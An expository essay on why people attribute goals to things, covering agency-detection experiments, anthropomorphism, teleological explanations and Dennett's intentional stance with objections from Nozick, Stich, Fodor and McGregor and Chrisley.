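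Running away from something also differs from believing that it is there. A person who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20 per cent doesn't believe that it will rain. Likewise, a walker could run from a 2 per cent chance of a bear while judging the chance to be exactly 2 per cent, and she would not be mistaken. McKay and Efferson (2010) emphasise this distinction between biased behaviour and biased belief. In their view, the new claim in the error-cost argument is that people avoid serious errors by holding beliefs that depart systematically from the evidence, which requires the further assumption that people have a limited capacity to form accurate beliefs. Haselton and Nettle's definition of belief removes the distinction, because it counts an animal as believing something whenever the animal behaves or reasons as if it were true.

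The calculation also covers only whether an agent is present, not what it wants. Guthrie's example of twigs lying in an improbably neat row comes closer to goals, since anyone who suspects that a person arranged them will wonder why. But *Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025) objects that someone who should be running from a bear doesn't need to work out what it is thinking, and that reasoning about another mind takes effort and distracts people from everything else. On this view, an alarm that kept people alive would not need to include such reasoning.

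### Whether people see too many agents

The psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the *hypersensitive agency detection device*. In his version, the device first registers that an agent is present, and people then use their ordinary capacity for thinking about minds to attribute beliefs and desires to that agent. He expected the device to be most active when people feel they might be prey.

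Experiments with moving shapes are weak evidence for this explanation, though its defenders often cite them. Haselton and Nettle cite Heider and Simmel's film and the later study of German and Amazonian adults, but in both cases people had moved the shapes with a purpose in mind, so a viewer who saw a chase was not mistaken. To test for oversensitivity, experimenters need to include displays that contain no agent, and to count both how often viewers see a goal that isn't there and how often they miss one that is.

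*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) reports six experiments with 233 people, mostly students. In four of them, participants watched moving white dots and said whether they saw a human figure. On half the trials, 12 of the dots moved like the joints of someone walking. On the other half, the same 12 movements appeared in scrambled positions. Between 48 and 192 further dots made the figure harder to find. The experimenters tried to frighten people with pictures of snakes and guns, or with horror music, and compared their answers with their answers after other pictures or during calmer music.

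The measure of bias comes from signal detection theory. If *H* is the proportion of trials with a walker on which a person reports one, and *A* is the proportion of trials without a walker on which she reports one, then

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A person who answers "yes" on 60 per cent of the trials with a walker and 20 per cent of those without has a *c* of about 0.29. A positive value means that she leans towards "no", and an oversensitive person should have a negative one.

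Threat did not make people report more walkers that were not there. In a further experiment, people explored either a dark basement or a desert in virtual reality while listening for spoken numbers in noise. Threat did not make them hear more voices either. In all five of these experiments, participants leaned towards "no agent". They leaned further that way when the noise became louder, whereas an oversensitive detector should do the opposite as the evidence gets worse.

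The remaining experiment gave a different result. Thirty-seven people watched short clips of geometrical shapes and pressed one of two buttons to say whether the shapes were moving intentionally. They answered "intentional" for 96.2 per cent of the clips with intentional movement, 10.3 per cent of those with mechanical movement and 55.1 per cent of those with random movement. The large error on random movement supports the projection explanation better than anything else in the six experiments. Fear doesn't explain the error, because horror music did not make people more likely to answer "intentional" overall. One possible explanation is that people see no physical cause for a random movement, whereas they seem to see what causes a mechanical one.

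Maij and colleagues admit that they did not frighten people much. The horror music in the shapes experiment raised average anxiety from 1.13 to 1.49 on a five-point scale, and the basement produced an average of 2.82, compared with 1.80 in the desert. One set of pictures failed altogether, because participants found dirty toilets and cockroaches as worrying as guns and snakes. The frightening material was also unrelated to the figures people were looking for, so seeing a picture of a gun gave them no particular reason to expect a walker among the dots.

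Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, removed this last weakness. They sent 199 people through a foggy virtual forest and asked them to press a button whenever they perceived a being. The forest contained none, so every press was a false alarm. They told everyone to expect the same number of beings, but told one group the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral. In their preregistered analysis, they did not find that people who expected hostile beings pressed the button more often.

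Changing how *many* agents people expect does have an effect. In an earlier virtual-reality experiment, *Agency detection in predictive minds*, Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019) varied people's expectations and how clearly they could see. Szymanek and colleagues report that people detected more agents that were not there when they expected more agents or could see less clearly. Willard and Russell-Wilks describe a similar result for voices in noise. Listeners who expected many voices heard some that were not there, and those who expected few missed some real ones.

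Andersen explains such results by *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and combines these predictions with the evidence by something like Bayes' rule. Suppose a dim shape in the fog is twice as probable if a being is there as if none is. Someone who first thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a being will now put it at 46 per cent, and someone who started at 5 per cent will put it at about 10 per cent. Telling them that the beings are dangerous changes neither the starting point nor the evidence, so it should not affect how many they see. On this account, people have no special detector for agents and no standing tendency to see too many, but see too many or too few depending on what they expect.

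The experimental evidence is mixed. Szymanek and colleagues cite two groups who did find more false detections under threat, although they too had frightened people with something unrelated to the task. Maij and colleagues mention a study in which frightening pictures led people to hear speech that was not there, but only if they were anxious by temperament. Defenders can also argue that the bias lies in people's expectations instead of in a detector. If evolution gave people a high starting estimate for specifically dangerous agents, the predictive account and the error-cost argument could both be right. The forest experiment could have revealed such an effect but did not find one.

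A better reply is that participants in the laboratory lose nothing by wrongly pressing either "yes" or "no", so anyone who adjusts their threshold to the stakes has no reason to lean towards seeing agents. These experiments therefore count against a fixed, oversensitive device of the kind Barrett described, but much less against the idea that people lower their threshold when missing an agent would harm them. Willard and Russell-Wilks review almost 30 years of work and conclude that no evidence supports the device. That goes slightly too far if it includes the studies of threat, whose results conflict, but nobody has shown the general lean towards agents that the device was supposed to produce.

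### Company, control and the wish for an explanation

Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that people attribute thoughts and desires to many things in which they perceive nothing like an agent, such as the weather. They conclude that this habit comes more from the search for an explanation than from false alarms, such as mistaking a rustle in the bushes for an agent. On their account, people treat a thing as having a mind when it matters to them and they cannot explain it more simply.

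They build on Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's 2007 account of *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human-like traits to non-human things. In that account, three factors lead people to anthropomorphize. People know more about human thoughts and desires than about most other causes, so these come to mind first. They also want to understand and influence the things around them, and treating something as a person suggests how to do so. And when they lack human company, they may look for it in non-human things.

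The account predicts that how much an object seems like a person depends on who is looking at it. Epley and colleagues (2008), and later Bartz and colleagues (2016), linked anthropomorphism to loneliness. For the second factor, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people attributed more of a mind to gadgets that behaved unpredictably than to gadgets that behaved as expected. Maij and colleagues add that people who feel less in control are readier to attribute human actions to inanimate objects. They also wondered whether loneliness had affected their own virtual-reality experiment, where participants reported slightly more voices in the empty desert than in the frightening basement, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

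People also look for somebody behind a bad outcome. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Maij and colleagues cite a study of this game in which people who received bad outcomes were more likely to think they were playing against a human rather than a computer. They cite another in which people attributed more intention to threatening events, such as a volcanic eruption, than to harmless ones, such as a sunset. Eruptions are also less predictable than sunsets, so either threat or unpredictability could explain the difference.

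The projection explanation predicts these findings, because the readiness to see a mind varies with the person as well as the object. But most of them come from answers to questions, and a lonely person who rates her alarm clock as having intentions may be describing how it feels to live with it. The ratings also seem to have little relation to how often people detect agents that aren't there. Maij and colleagues gave 130 of their participants a questionnaire on anthropomorphism, which asked, for example, how far they agreed that the ocean is conscious. Those with higher scores were not reliably more inclined to report agents in the experiments, as they ought to have been if one oversensitive detector produced both habits.

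Anthropologists have described the same wish for explanation when much more is at stake. Evans-Pritchard (1937) wrote about a granary in Central Africa that collapsed on several people. The local Azande attributed the deaths to witchcraft. They already knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell at that moment on those people. Willard and Russell-Wilks use this case to show that people may add a mind to a physical explanation that they fully accept. They also cite Malinowski's report that Pacific islanders performed more rituals before deep-sea fishing, where success depended largely on luck, than before safer kinds of fishing.

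### Purposes in nature

People may explain rain by saying that it falls to water plants. This habit is separate from mistaking things for predators or treating them as company, which people rarely do with rain. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues have studied such explanations since the 1990s. Kelemen (1999) found that children readily give purposes to natural things. Later studies examined whether adults give up these explanations or only learn to suppress them.

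Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked adults to judge, under time pressure, explanations like "the sun makes light so that plants can grow". Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) did the same with physical scientists, and Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) studied people with Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory and reasoning. Willard and Russell-Wilks take this work to show that the tendency to accept such explanations survives into adulthood and appears when distraction or illness prevents people from overriding it. On this reading, scientific education suppresses the belief that nature has purposes but does not remove it.

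A sceptic can argue that scientists who answer "true" may have misread the sentence without believing that the sun has a purpose. "So that" can mean "for the purpose of" or only "with the result that", and the sun does make light with the result that plants can grow. A scientist with a few seconds to decide may check that both halves of the sentence are true and related, and press "true" before she considers how "so that" connects them.

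Experimenters can partly separate these readings by their choice of sentences. If people accept any sentence that names a true consequence, they should also accept "the sun makes light so that curtains can fade". If they accept the sentence about plants but reject the one about curtains, they must be checking for more than a true consequence. They might still mean only that the light is good for plants. A more direct test would be to ask whether the sun would shine if there had never been any plants. Someone who says it would is not using the plants to explain the light, even if she accepted the sentence. Aristotle's imagined opponent likewise held that rain makes corn grow but does not fall for that purpose.

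The study of Alzheimer's disease has a similar ambiguity. The illness may remove the ability to suppress a belief in purposes, but it may also remove knowledge of physical causes. A person who no longer remembers why it rains can still see what rain is good for, and may offer that as the explanation. She would then be falling back on purposes, as people do when they cannot explain a storm, rather than revealing a belief she had always held.

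Even someone who accepts the sentence about the sun in its strongest sense still hasn't attributed a goal to the sun. If she believes that a god made the sun for the sake of plants, the goal belongs to the god, and the sun has a function, like the bell on a typewriter. Willard and Russell-Wilks similarly suggest that people see a purpose in important and complex things and then infer that somebody designed them. Studies of purposes in nature may therefore show that people project functions or imagine designers, but they provide only indirect evidence that people see physical processes as pursuing goals of their own.

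### Impressions, ways of speaking and beliefs

Attributing a goal can mean having the impression that one triangle is chasing another, saying that a car refuses to start, or believing that a spirit sent a storm. Being wrong means something different in each case, and most experiments measure only one of the three.

An impression is how something looks or sounds before the viewer has thought about it. It can be wrong even when the viewer knows better, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. False impressions are easy to produce. Maij and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported faces in 30 to 40 per cent of images that contained only random noise, and their own participants saw intention in over half of the random clips. The darts that seemed to hunt a disc are another example. But such impressions often do not last. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite evidence that people who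 see a face in an object correct the mistake within about a quarter of a second, and they note that even small children know that a doll with a lifelike face is not alive. So people often form false impressions, mainly when what they see is unclear or artificial, but many of these have no further effect.

It is much harder to show that a way of speaking is a mistake. Nobody would correct the electrician who told Dennett what lightning wants, unless he acted as if lightning could be persuaded. Willard and Russell-Wilks similarly argue that the women who told stories about Heider and Simmel's film did not think the shapes were alive and in love, but were describing the scene they took the experimenters to be showing them. This is surely right about what the women believed, but the shapes may still have looked alive and in love to them. People can speak metaphorically about something they vividly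 see, and the women's words aren't enough to tell how much of the story they saw and how much was a conventional way of describing it. Answers to "the sun makes light so that plants can grow" have the same weakness, so neither kind of study can establish an error on its own.

Communities that perform a ritual to bring rain spend time and goods on it, and they choose the ritual to suit what they think the rain, or whoever sends it, wants. If nobody is sending the rain, this is a serious error that lasts for generations. But it doesn't follow that each believer projected the goal herself. Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2019), in *Seeking the supernatural*, argue that people acquire general religious beliefs, such as that a god exists, mostly from the culture around them. In their model, agency detection has the smaller part of making an existing belief personal. Shtulman (2017), in *Do religious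 experiences shape religious beliefs or religious concepts?*, sums this up with an example. A person first learns that God answers prayers, and an experience in which she seems to detect God then helps to persuade her that he answered hers. Barrett himself later argued, with Jonathan Lanman, that false alarms may strengthen and spread beliefs that a culture already has, even if they do not create them.

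People can also give up beliefs of this kind when they learn a rival explanation. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, people in China gave up rainmaking rituals because they had learned a different account of what causes rain, not because they had noticed that the rituals failed. The new account made it implausible that a ritual could affect rain.

Bayes' rule shows why this would happen, and also how the two explanations of the habit fit together. Suppose that a woman considers only two possibilities on a given night. Either a spirit is angry, which she thinks has a probability of 0.1 and would bring a violent storm half the time, or nothing in particular is going on, in which case a storm has a probability of 0.02. A storm comes. Her confidence that the spirit is angry should rise to

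(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74.

Now suppose that she has also learned about weather fronts. She gives a front a probability of 0.4, expects it to bring a storm half the time, and leaves 0.5 for nothing in particular. Her confidence in the angry spirit after the same storm is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.19.

She starts out as willing to believe in the spirit as before and reasons in the same way, but now she has another explanation to compare it with. An observer uses the same kind of inference to tell which end of a corridor a mouse is heading for. It works there because the mouse does have a goal and the observer has included the right one among the possibilities. When the right explanation is missing, people choose from whatever is left, and they often choose a mind because minds are what they know best.

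People can therefore track real differences in behaviour and still project goals onto storms. How often they do each remains in dispute, and the experiments cannot settle it because the experimenters decided in advance how many mistakes were possible. Every sighting in the virtual forest had to be a mistake, whereas seeing a purpose in the shapes could not be a mistake when people had steered them with one. Measuring the error rate in ordinary life would require recording the goals that people attribute over a normal day and checking each one. Most of these attributions would probably concern other people and animals, which usually do have goals, even if observers sometimes pick the wrong one.

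## Goal attribution as a method of prediction

Someone who thinks that a mouse wants cheese can usually predict which way it will run, but blaming storms on an angry spirit doesn't help anyone predict the next one. For Dennett, something really has goals if and only if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever first led people to see goals in it.

In 1971, Dennett defined an *intentional system* as anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempt to predict it. Calling a chess computer an intentional system did not imply that it really has desires, and Dennett thought the predictions would be the same whether one called them desires or "goal-specifications".

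Ten years later, Dennett went much further, claiming that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. It has whatever beliefs, desires and goals are included in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. On this view, if the best method of predicting the mouse includes the goal of eating the cheese, the mouse has that goal, and there is nothing more to find out about whether it does.

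### How an observer chooses beliefs and goals

An observer taking the intentional stance usually assumes that a system believes the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A person at a party could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but she probably has no belief about it because she doesn't care. Dennett starts by attributing desires for survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few other things that need no further reason. An observer who attributes a false belief or a harmful desire needs a special explanation, such as that somebody lied to the person.

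An observer can also predict the behavior of unfamiliar creatures by attributing goals to them. Dennett imagines a planet where unfamiliar things move about, multiply and react to events. If natural selection has shaped them, the observer can work out what in their surroundings would harm or help them, given how they are built, and expect them to avoid what is harmful and seek what is helpful. She can make these predictions without assuming that the creatures eat, sleep or listen.

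Predictions based on goals are often inexact but still useful. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen are sensible, so an opponent who expects a sensible move can rule out most of them. Similarly, an observer may be unable to predict what a stock trader will buy today but be nearly certain that he won't buy utilities.

Dennett also argued that psychologists could not get the same predictions from the simpler laws B. F. Skinner wanted, which connect stimuli with responses and mention no beliefs or desires. Suppose a trainer uses food to teach a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned a set of bodily movements, it should take four steps and miss the bar. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food will expect it to take a fifth step to reach the bar.

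Skinner's defenders could say that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the lowering of the bar, rather than a set of movements. Dennett replies with a man trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures. The man is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another. If he has learned only to produce an effect, he should choose the line that *is* longer. Presumably he will choose the one that looks longer, so predicting his choice requires attributing a belief to him as well as a goal. These are thought experiments and depend on the reader sharing Dennett's expectations, though few people would doubt that the mouse would take the fifth step.

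Such predictions succeed without revealing anything about how the system works. If somebody asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say 35, and so would Martians who understood the question. Dennett called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes the intelligence that psychology should explain.

### The lectern

If having a goal requires only predictability, it may be too easy to have one. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. He supposes that the lectern is perfectly rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with those beliefs and desires would keep still, as the lectern does.

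Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives nobody any new predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and some computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict their behavior.

Moving things shows whether attributing a goal helps to predict behaviour. If somebody moves a mouse's cheese, an observer can predict where the mouse will go. Suppose someone says that a lectern stays still because it wants to be at the centre of the world and believes it is there. If two porters push it into the corridor, it should resist or come back, but it does neither. One could say that it now believes the corridor is the centre of the world, but one would have to see where the lectern was before deciding what it believed.

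If a thing has goals because we can't predict it in any other way, then whether it has them depends on how clever we are, which makes this answer awkward. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything to predict it. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's.

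### The Martian who knows all the physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this worry into an objection. He imagined Martians who understand our physical workings as well as engineers understand thermostats. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the printed closing prices days in advance, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. They would not need the intentional stance, so it seems that for them we would have no beliefs or goals.

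Dennett replies that they would be missing something that is objectively there. In his example, a Martian watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicts every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in the same way. A Martian who did not see this would know exactly what happened without knowing which differences mattered to the market's reaction.

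Dennett illustrates the point with a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and asks him to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that stops the car from hitting another car at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him because she knew nothing about the junction.

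A member of an Oxford audience objected that the Martian could also calculate what the Earthling would say, so her prediction would not surprise him. Dennett accepted this but thought the Martian would still be baffled, because he would foresee her sentence without understanding how a piece of machinery so cut off from the relevant facts could produce a true one.

Dennett admits that the story has another flaw. A Martian who enters a contest with someone is already treating her as a being with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett uses this to argue that anyone who observes, predicts and communicates must see himself as an intentional system, so the Martians must have the concept even though they might fail to apply it to us.

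McGregor and Chrisley point out a more serious weakness, which is that Dennett lets his Martian reason only forwards, from the present state of every particle to the next. Such a Martian would be just as amazed by someone who sees a rock rolling down a rugged slope with nothing to stop it and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. Her prediction is right even though she ignores every bounce, but nobody concludes that the rock wants to reach the bottom. The same objection applies to Dennett's stockbroker example, since countless different series of bounces would also have taken the rock across the line. Dennett's examples therefore show that a particle-by-particle calculation can miss large-scale regularities, but they don't show that describing those regularities requires goals and beliefs.

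### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what it takes for a regularity to exist whether or not anyone notices it. He uses six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row starts with ten black dots and alternates between black and white every ten dots, so each frame has five black squares. A program then changes some of the dots at random, more in some frames than in others.

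Suppose someone wants to send an exact copy of a frame. The least efficient way is to send it dot by dot, which takes one bit, or yes-or-no answer, for each of the 900 dots. If only 1 per cent of the dots break the rule, sending the rule and a list of the nine exceptions takes far fewer bits. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions, which is enough to locate any one of the 900 dots, so the exceptions take about 90 bits. If half the dots break the rule, knowing the rule doesn't help in guessing any of them, and sending it saves nothing.

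Dennett does not work out the cases in between, where the method of listing matters. At ten bits each, the exceptions already take 900 bits when only 10 per cent of the dots are wrong. A better code treats the whole arrangement of exceptions as one choice among all the possible arrangements. If *p* is the proportion of exceptions, such a code needs on average about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

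The table compares the two methods. Both also need a few more bits to state the rule.

| Dots that break the rule | Number of exceptions | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the better code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

With the better code, mentioning the squares still shortens the description when a quarter of the dots are wrong. As Dennett says, it only makes the description longer when half are wrong.

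Dennett builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, in which a series is random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. He counts a pattern in some data as real if the data has a description shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone can find that description. It would be cheating to call one frame "F" and send the single letter, because a code with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

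Under this definition, a pattern can exist whether or not anyone can see it. If somebody replaced each group of four dots in a fairly clean frame with a symbol for that group, the result would look like nonsense to most people, although the squares would still be there to find. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns in our data that we have never suspected.

Dennett then moves from dots to goals using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. These rules determine everything that happens, so anyone can predict it perfectly by counting neighbours. But mathematicians have proved that some arrangements of cells would work as a general-purpose computer. One such arrangement, which could also copy itself,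 would need about ten trillion cells.

A computer of this kind could play chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by working out the best move and expecting the cells that represent it to appear. Otherwise, she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Her prediction could fail if the program played badly or if stray cells drifted in and broke the machine. Since she already knows the laws of nature in this world completely, the intentional stance is useful here because it saves so much work, not because it makes up for ignorance of those laws.

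A short description is not enough to establish a goal, however. The lectern's behaviour can be described simply as "it stays where it is". To have a goal in Dennett's sense, a system must have a pattern that beliefs and desires describe better than anything simpler does. The description must also predict behaviour that the observer has not yet seen, since one can always find a neat formula for a few past events. McAllister similarly finds two tests of a real pattern in Dennett's work, economy of description and *projectability*, or whether the pattern extends to new cases.

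### Goals for an observer who has never heard of them

Dennett's definitions are also somewhat circular. He defines the intentional stance as treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, then defines having a belief as being predictable from the intentional stance. McGregor and Chrisley try to explain which features of a physical system make the stance work, without mentioning minds.

This is why the scientist who watches the ball and the blob, called the "ultra-scientist", has no folk psychology. Psychologists often test children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and Anne moves it to another box. They then ask where Sally will look for it. Young children tend to fail by pointing to the box where the marble is now. The ultra-scientist "doesn't even fail" this test, because she has no idea what looking for something is. If asked which box the Sally object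 will move towards, she says she has not observed it often enough to know.

As before, she can predict the blob by working back from where it usually ends up, under the same chute as the ball. She could also reason forwards, because she knows how the ball is released and which settings send it down which chute. But the slope is so rugged that the settings for the left-hand chute form a long list of numbers with no visible order. Saying that the blob goes where the ball goes is much shorter. If the ball went left whenever she released it to the left, she could predict the blob from the release and would have no reason to mention the outcome. Dennett's frames illustrate the same difference in length.

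McGregor and Chrisley support this reasoning with a short calculation. Suppose that half the trials use settings for the left-hand chute, that the ball comes out of the expected chute 99 per cent of the time, and that the blob ends up under the same chute as the ball in 90 per cent of all trials. The blob can't end up on the left if it travels right, or the other way round. Then it can travel right after a left-hand setting only if it misses the ball, which happens in 10 per cent of all trials, or if the ball itself goes the wrong way, which happens in 1 per cent. That makes at most 11 per cent of all trials. Since left-hand settings account for half of the trials,

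P(blob travels right | left-hand setting) ≤ 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22.

So the blob travels left at least 78 per cent of the time after a left-hand setting.

So far she has something like a goal but nothing like a belief, and a force like magnetism could be pulling the blob towards the ball. Someone who reasoned about people in this way would expect Sally to go straight to the box that now contains her marble. McGregor and Chrisley call this way of reasoning the "teleological stance", the name Gergely and Csibra use for a similar stance they attribute to infants.

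They then change the experiment so that the scientist needs more to make a prediction. The slope stands inside a lead-lined box hung from a few cables in a vacuum chamber. She releases the ball with settings that would normally send it out of chute 1. After the front of the box closes, she switches on a magnetic field inside it that sends the ball to chute 2. The task is to predict which side of the line the blob will be on after three seconds.

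If she relied on the usual outcome alone, she would predict that the blob will move to the side nearer chute 2, because the ball will come out there. But she has good reason to think that no effect of the field can reach the blob. The lead blocks most electromagnetic effects, there is no air to carry vibrations, and the cables carry very few. The blob's next movement must depend on its own state and on what reaches its surface, and the field changes neither. She should therefore expect it to move towards chute 1, as it would on an ordinary trial.

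If she is right, the blob goes to the wrong chute and she has predicted its mistake. She made the prediction by asking what would bring the blob and the ball together in a world where nobody had switched on the field. In her reasoning, that imaginary world functions as a false belief and meeting the ball functions as a goal. This recovers the link between beliefs and goals that folk psychology relies on.

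McGregor and Chrisley give three conditions for reasoning like this:

1. In certain starting conditions, the system tends to behave in a way that brings about a particular outcome later.
2. The most practical way to predict what it does in between is to reason from the starting conditions and the outcome together.
3. Something can happen on the way that would prevent the outcome if the system carried on as before, but that cannot affect the system's behaviour until the time when the outcome was due.

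The first two conditions justify an explanation by goals, and adding the third justifies an explanation by something like false beliefs. The authors regard the conditions as sufficient but not necessary. They describe their argument as heuristic rather than rigorous, and they decline to say what it implies about beliefs or goals *in* the blob. They also do not explain why such systems exist. They describe the scientist as wanting to make predictions, so their argument still refers to a mind, although her account of the blob does not.

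The conditions may also be too broad. Suppose someone puts a board across the bottom of the rugged slope while the rock is still rolling. The rock tends to reach the bottom, the easiest way to predict its progress may be to assume that it will, and the board doesn't affect the rock until the rock hits it. The rock seems to satisfy all three conditions, so it would behave as if it wanted to get to the bottom and believed that the way was clear. McGregor and Chrisley say that predicting a rock from its final position need not involve anything like intentionality, but their conditions, as stated, don't explain why not.

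Unlike the rock, the blob copes with something complicated. It gets no more information about the ball after the box closes, so it must somehow have used the ball's first movements to arrive at the correct chute for an ordinary trial. The scientist herself cannot find a simple description of how those movements determine the chute. This makes the blob seem clever in a way that the rock does not, but McGregor and Chrisley leave it for later research and do not make it one of their conditions.

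### When people are irrational

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people are often irrational, and that we can still use folk psychology to explain and predict what they do. For example, a gambler who has seen a coin come up heads five times in a row may think that tails is now due. His friends can easily explain why he bets on tails, and they could have predicted it. But a rational agent who knew that the coin was fair would think heads and tails equally likely. If the intentional stance predicts only what a rational agent would do, it can't be used to predict the gambler's bet.

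Dennett had discussed irrationality before Stich raised this objection. When a prediction fails, he recommends first looking for something the person did not know, or for a goal that mattered more to them. If that doesn't work, the observer can weaken the assumption of rationality. For example, if a creature drew a certain kind of conclusion correctly about some subjects but not others, the observer would stop crediting it with the general rule and instead credit it with a separate rule for each subject where it reasons well.

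An observer can treat the gambler in this way. If he falsely believes that coins even out, betting on tails is sensible. Treating him this way becomes harder if he also sincerely says that every toss is fifty-fifty. Each extra rule the observer adds makes her predictions more cumbersome, and eventually she is describing how his mind happens to work and not what a rational agent would do. Dennett accepts that she has then switched to the design stance. He compares this to how an asylum attendant manages a patient who compulsively does the opposite of what anyone suggests.

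In his later paper, Dennett concludes that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. This is easier to accept for someone whose beliefs are muddled than for the gambler, whose friends can easily say what he thinks. Stich's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that people interpret each other by assuming that they are rational.

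It is a weaker objection to the claim that predictive success makes an attribution true. An observer could replace perfect rationality with a more accurate account of how people choose, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum did when they assumed that agents sometimes take a wrong step. She would still be attributing the goals that give the best predictions. But she would have to decide how much of the behaviour to attribute to the goal and how much to bad reasoning, which she did not have to do when she assumed perfect rationality.

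### Whether goals depend on who is looking

A *realist* about goals holds that a thing has them or lacks them regardless of what anyone thinks. An *instrumentalist* holds that talk of goals is a tool for prediction, and that asking whether the goals exist is like asking whether lines of longitude do. Dennett has always resisted being classified as either. He says that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

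Dennett's favourite comparison for beliefs and desires is with a centre of gravity, a mathematically defined point that nobody could find by cutting an object open but that is very useful to know when loading a ship. He contrasts it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Any abstract points that deserve to be called real deserve it because they help to describe real forces, and Dennett thinks beliefs and desires qualify in the same way.

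The philosopher Richard Rorty was less willing to see anything real in the pattern. As Dennett presents him, Rorty could say that folk psychology seems successful only because its users encourage one another. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish it from astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. He says that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but never by betting on them.

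Jerry Fodor, a realist about beliefs, thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett replies that a clear pattern need not come from an equally clear process. To illustrate this, he made a second set of frames by scattering black dots more thickly in some places than in others. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the frame and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. This gradually produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although none of the steps involved a rule about bars. Similarly, he suggests, many small processes in the brain could produce behaviour that seems to follow from a few definite beliefs.

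If only the pattern matters, two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that Jones is wrong a third of the time and that every bet wins or loses one pound. Brown averages 90 pence a bet and Jones about 33 pence. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones makes slightly more. Both are responding to something real, and which pattern is better depends on how much time they have and how much a mistake costs.

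The same could happen when they interpret a person. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown agree about most of what Ella believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. If Brown is right, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what Ella would order for dinner. Dennett thinks that the two interpretations could be equally reliable over the long run, and that no deeper fact would show which one described her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett considers this comparison too reassuring, because Jones and Brown make different predictions about Ella, while switching temperature scales never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze.

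Many people will find this hard to accept, since whether Ella intended to die seems to be a fact about her, not about how best to predict her behaviour. Dennett had earlier described such cases as practically negligible for human beings. He argued that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its behaviour gives us little reason to say that its goal concerns heat. If engineers gave it eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit fewer and fewer other roles. A person has so many connections with the world that hardly any other interpretation would fit. But this argument only makes rival interpretations unlikely; it does not rule them out.

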